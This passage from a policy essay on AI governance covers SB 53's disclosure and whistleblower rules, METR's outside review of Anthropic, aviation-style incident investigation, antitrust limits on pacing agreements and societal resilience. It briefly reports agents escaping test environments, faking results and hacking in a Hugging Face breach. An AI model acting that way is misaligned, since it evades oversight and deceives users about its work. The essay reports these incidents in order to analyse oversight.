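Evidence from other industries is mixed. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that American workplaces would have had roughly a fifth to a third more deaths without workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries. In medicine, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that a higher risk of being sued mostly didn't improve care. A likely reason for the difference is that a large employer's insurance premium rises with its own accident record, while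 a doctor's usually depends on specialty and location. A developer that pays its own damages would be more like the employer. But it's usually much harder to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide than that a factory injured a worker.

### Disclosure and whistleblower protection

SB 53 relies mainly on feedback. Developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

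*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53 a year after it passed. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

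So far SB 53 depends more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and suspicion. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents.

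The Hugging Face breach was the first big test of California's SB 53, and the state said the breach fell below the law's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents didn't hurt anyone. This threshold spares the state from trivial reports, but it also excludes the near misses that would give the earliest warning. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

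Whistleblowers are supposed to fill such gaps, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed the group that SB 53 protects. The law's main protection against retaliation now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. In the example of the deleted backups, that includes the safety team. It probably doesn't include the assistant, who saw the product chief's emails about the bonus and is most likely to know the social cause. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the assistant for reporting a crime or a regulatory violation, but rushing a launch is usually neither.

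The penalties are also small. The company in the liability example earned $200 million by launching early. A $1 million fine would take back half of 1 percent of that, even if the state were certain to catch the company. Fines for several violations would total more, and bad publicity might cost more than any fine.

Research on other kinds of disclosure suggests that its effects are hard to measure. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the case with more data and found no such effect. They thought a regional salmonella outbreak before the policy had made the later decline look like a result of the grades. It will probably be at least as hard to tell whether publishing a 60-page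 AI safety framework works, since few customers read such documents.

Whistleblowers can expose wrongdoing, but they often suffer for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees exposed a much larger share of the frauds in health care, where they can collect part of what the government recovers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them, so adding a reward might bring more people forward.

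Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a modest law was the realistic place to start. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This seems right if legislators use the resulting evidence to write stronger rules, but less convincing if companies can cite a published framework as proof that no further rules are needed.

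The small number of experts also creates a risk of capture, in which an industry's overseers come to share its interests. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone softened a judgment, and a state that refused to hire or consult people with industry connections would have very few experts left.

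### Outside review

An outside reviewer checks the information that a company gives everyone else. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented example for AI. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

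METR then did its own assessment. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

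METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review may have influenced Anthropic's filing five days later about its research-automation threshold, although the filing relied on expectations of future models. In May, METR (2026) had disagreed more bluntly, writing that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

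But readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that METR also acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

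Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the AI race. But a government body with security clearances could still read the full evidence and check whether METR's summary was fair. Tax inspectors and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets this way. The redactions are therefore a good reason not to rely on publication alone, but they are a weaker argument against outside review.

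Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill may also go easy on it. METR is unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several developers. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. That is a good reason to omit a claim, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back will find it easier to accept. Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem, since access can influence a reviewer much as a fee would.

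An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made pollution audits more accurate by changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles when the true figure was 59 percent. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some plants, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

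Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, so the size of that effect may not carry over to AI audits, but the problem with letting companies choose their auditors probably does. Illinois's yearly audits will have this problem because each developer will choose its own auditor. California also adopted laws in 2026 that set standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A state could go further by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee charged to every developer.

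### Incident reports and independent investigation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

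The United States created a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, can't punish them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they usually avoid a penalty. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can't write rules, so it can criticize the regulator without having to defend rules of its own. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations.

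Flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly 39-fold improvement. Reporting and investigation can't explain all of this improvement, because engines, navigation and training got better too. But the effects of institutions and technology are hard to separate. After the TWA crash, the regulator required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Airlines adopted this technical remedy everywhere because an institution learned of the problem and made them.

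The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the same institutions can fail. The regulator had handed much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, in October 2018, the regulator estimated that the design could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. A better reporting system wouldn't have helped, because the regulator already had the feedback it needed but gave the wrong instruction.

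AI has the beginnings of a system for investigating incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or faking results. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would interview staff, search the training data for similar behavior and run the models involved. Unlike crash investigators, who can't fly the same aircraft again with one part changed, they could retrain a model without a suspect batch of data and see whether the misbehavior disappears.

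METR also wants investigators to ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. That is close to asking whether the remedy matches the diagnosis, and it is one of the questions that OpenAI's agreement excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to accept such an agreement.

Mandatory reporting could backfire if companies respond by looking less carefully for incidents. Aviation deals with part of this problem by rewarding honesty about mistakes. A law for AI could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, increase them for concealment, and require the monitoring that would detect incidents. It would also need people to read the reports. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will matter most in California.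 Without enough readers, the state could receive an accurate alert and fail to respond usefully, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

### Agreeing to slow down

Each of these remedies can stop a careful developer from losing ground to a careless one only if it applies to both. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as Willison quotes it. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories want the tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary, which is a smaller request than a slowdown now.

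The letter responds to the collective action problem that Anthropic describes in its safety policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly share this view. An agreement to slow down would directly address the race between AI labs.

In September, the lead legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws went further than the letter. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the companies to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing, and wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They evidently don't think their own disclosure laws are enough.

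But a private agreement of this kind could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges usually don't weigh the benefits of a deal to limit output before condemning it. Good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978, a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court ruled that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the society couldn't justify its ban by arguing that competition was unsafe.

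Antitrust law lets companies jointly ask a government for rules, as the signatories did, and gives them more freedom to develop shared safety standards than to agree on release dates. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Courts haven't ruled on an agreement to delay AI for safety, so lawyers can only argue from older cases.

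Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Engineers had worked out that agreement in technical meetings, the same setting in which AI companies would discuss safety. A pacing agreement could protect the leading developers from smaller rivals, or set a low standard that nobody has a reason to exceed. Having a government approve and publish the terms would reduce these risks.

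Critics of the letter raised this concern about capture. According to the AI Daily Brief, others called the letter naive about China and asked why an industry needs Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The letter's request for an international effort partly answers the point about China, but only if China takes part and each side can verify what the other is doing. The question about Washington is fair to the extent that companies can delay their own releases, as Anthropic did in November, but it's less fair about the race, which one company can't end alone.

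A deeper worry is that pacing would let some group choose the direction of the whole technology. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz accepts that it would and that people have reasons to fear this. He replies that humans can't stay in control of very powerful AI unless somebody makes collective choices, so people should work on making them well. This reply is persuasive only to people who share his view of the danger. Someone who expects slower AI progress would see much less reason to give anyone that power.

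No agreement to pace AI development has ever operated, so the evidence comes from different cases. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments. Researchers seem to have complied until guidelines were ready, but few of them had a commercial product at stake. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, has ended about 99 percent of the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. AI developers have a lot of money at stake and no obvious substitute for a more capable model. The Montreal example suggests that an AI treaty would have to penalize countries that stay out, perhaps by controlling access to advanced chips.

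### Societal resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect that highly capable models will remain widely available and that developers and governments will often fail to keep dangerous abilities out of people's hands. They therefore want a broad set of defenses in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part. They also think that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, institutions have some time to adapt, though the three writers think this will require serious reform.

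Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI designs drugs very quickly, clinical trials will still take years. People who expect AI to remove every obstacle tend to ignore this delay, while people who want to protect existing institutions tend to point it out and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They accept that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but object to treating the status quo as a goal.

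This case for resilience is weaker if AI starts to automate its own development, because institutions would then have less time. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't contradict this, since it concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the papers were open-ended research. But a hospital needs backups under either forecast, because it can face an AI-assisted cyberattack before anyone has automated research.

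Natural disasters provide strong evidence that resilience can save lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country later built shelters, warning systems and a network of volunteers. When a cyclone of similar or greater strength struck in 2007, many more people reached safety and fewer than 5,000 died.

A developer might take more risks if it knows that others will absorb the damage, whereas building shelters doesn't make a cyclone stronger. Governments could limit this risk-taking by charging developers for part of the protection, which would combine resilience with liability.

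Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functions of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A power company that uses an AI system to balance its grid creates a new way for the grid to fail. If it does fail, people who never chose the system will lose their electricity.

An August 2026 proposal would hold companies responsible for such choices. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt a method that researchers had designed for countries, and use it on companies that deploy AI agents. They examine three things:

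- **Vulnerability:** how much the company increases society's exposure, for example by putting agents into critical infrastructure.
- **Coping:** whether it helps people respond to a failure, with monitoring tools or customer support.
- **Adaptation:** whether it helps people prevent future failures, for example by limiting risky uses and sharing what it has learned.

Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience makes new technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to cope with it. They partly answer this by assessing the companies that create the exposure. Their method also covers companies that most safety ratings ignore because those ratings focus on the developers that train the models.

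The trial of the method on Microsoft used the company's public documents. This is a sensible way to test a set of indicators, but a regular assessment done this way would reward companies for writing well. A company could score well by describing a monitoring tool that few customers turn on. If regulators adopted the method, they would also need evidence of what happens in practice. For instance, they could ask a power company to switch off its AI system during a planned exercise and measure how long its staff take to balance the grid by hand.
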